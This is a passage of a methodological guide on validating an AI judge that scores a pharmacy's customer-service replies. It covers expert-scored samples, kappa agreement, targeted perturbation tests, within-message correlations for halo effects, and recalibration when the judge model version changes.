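**1. The evaluator should collect a small sample that experts have scored.** Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-scored essays were enough to correct most of the error that adjusting a judge's strictness can correct. Checking several aspects may take more examples, especially if faults are rare. The sample should include replies with different strengths and faults, and at least two experts should score each reply independently. The evaluator should hold some replies back when improving the rubric. Other AI judges can't replace the experts, since Han and Kim's judges came to agree with each other without agreeing more with people.

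**2. Measuring agreement for each aspect.** For each aspect, the evaluator should compare the judge with the experts, and the experts with each other, using weighted kappa and the average difference in scores. Correlation alone can miss differences in strictness. The judges in Sunkavalli's study correlated about equally well with human scores, but the strictest and most lenient differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. The evaluator should also compare the judge with a simple baseline. On one dataset that Rao and Callison-Burch used, giving every reply the same score on each criterion was right 60.0% of the time, and all three language models did worse.

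**3. Damage one aspect at a time.** The rules that Zhong and colleagues used to train UniEval can also produce test cases:

| Change to a good reply | Score that should fall |
|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase or shuffle a few words | Fluency |
| Change a number, or replace a word with its opposite | Faithfulness |
| Replace the sentence about the customer's feelings with a neutral one | Empathy |
| Reword a sentence without changing its meaning, tone or quality | None |

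In any damage test, people should first confirm which aspects each edit affects, because shuffling words to reduce fluency can also make the advice unclear. The evaluator then records the average change in every score.

**4. Correlations within the same input.** The pharmacy should collect several replies to each customer message, ideally at least four, and subtract the message's average score for each aspect from each reply's score. This keeps differences between easy and difficult messages from inflating the correlations between aspects. If the judge's correlations are then much higher than the experts', its scores probably show a halo effect.

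**5. The tests need repeating when the judge model changes.** All five changes of model version in Sunkavalli's study made the scores stricter or more lenient, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Without a correction, such a shift could look like a sudden change in the quality of the texts. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions revealed four of the five shifts, but the smallest would have needed about 100 essays. The pharmacy should therefore keep a fixed set of replies, score it with both versions and correct for any shift before comparing old and new results. It should do this while the old version is still available, since one of Sunkavalli's judges became unavailable during the study. The damage test needs repeating as well, because a new version may differ in more than strictness.
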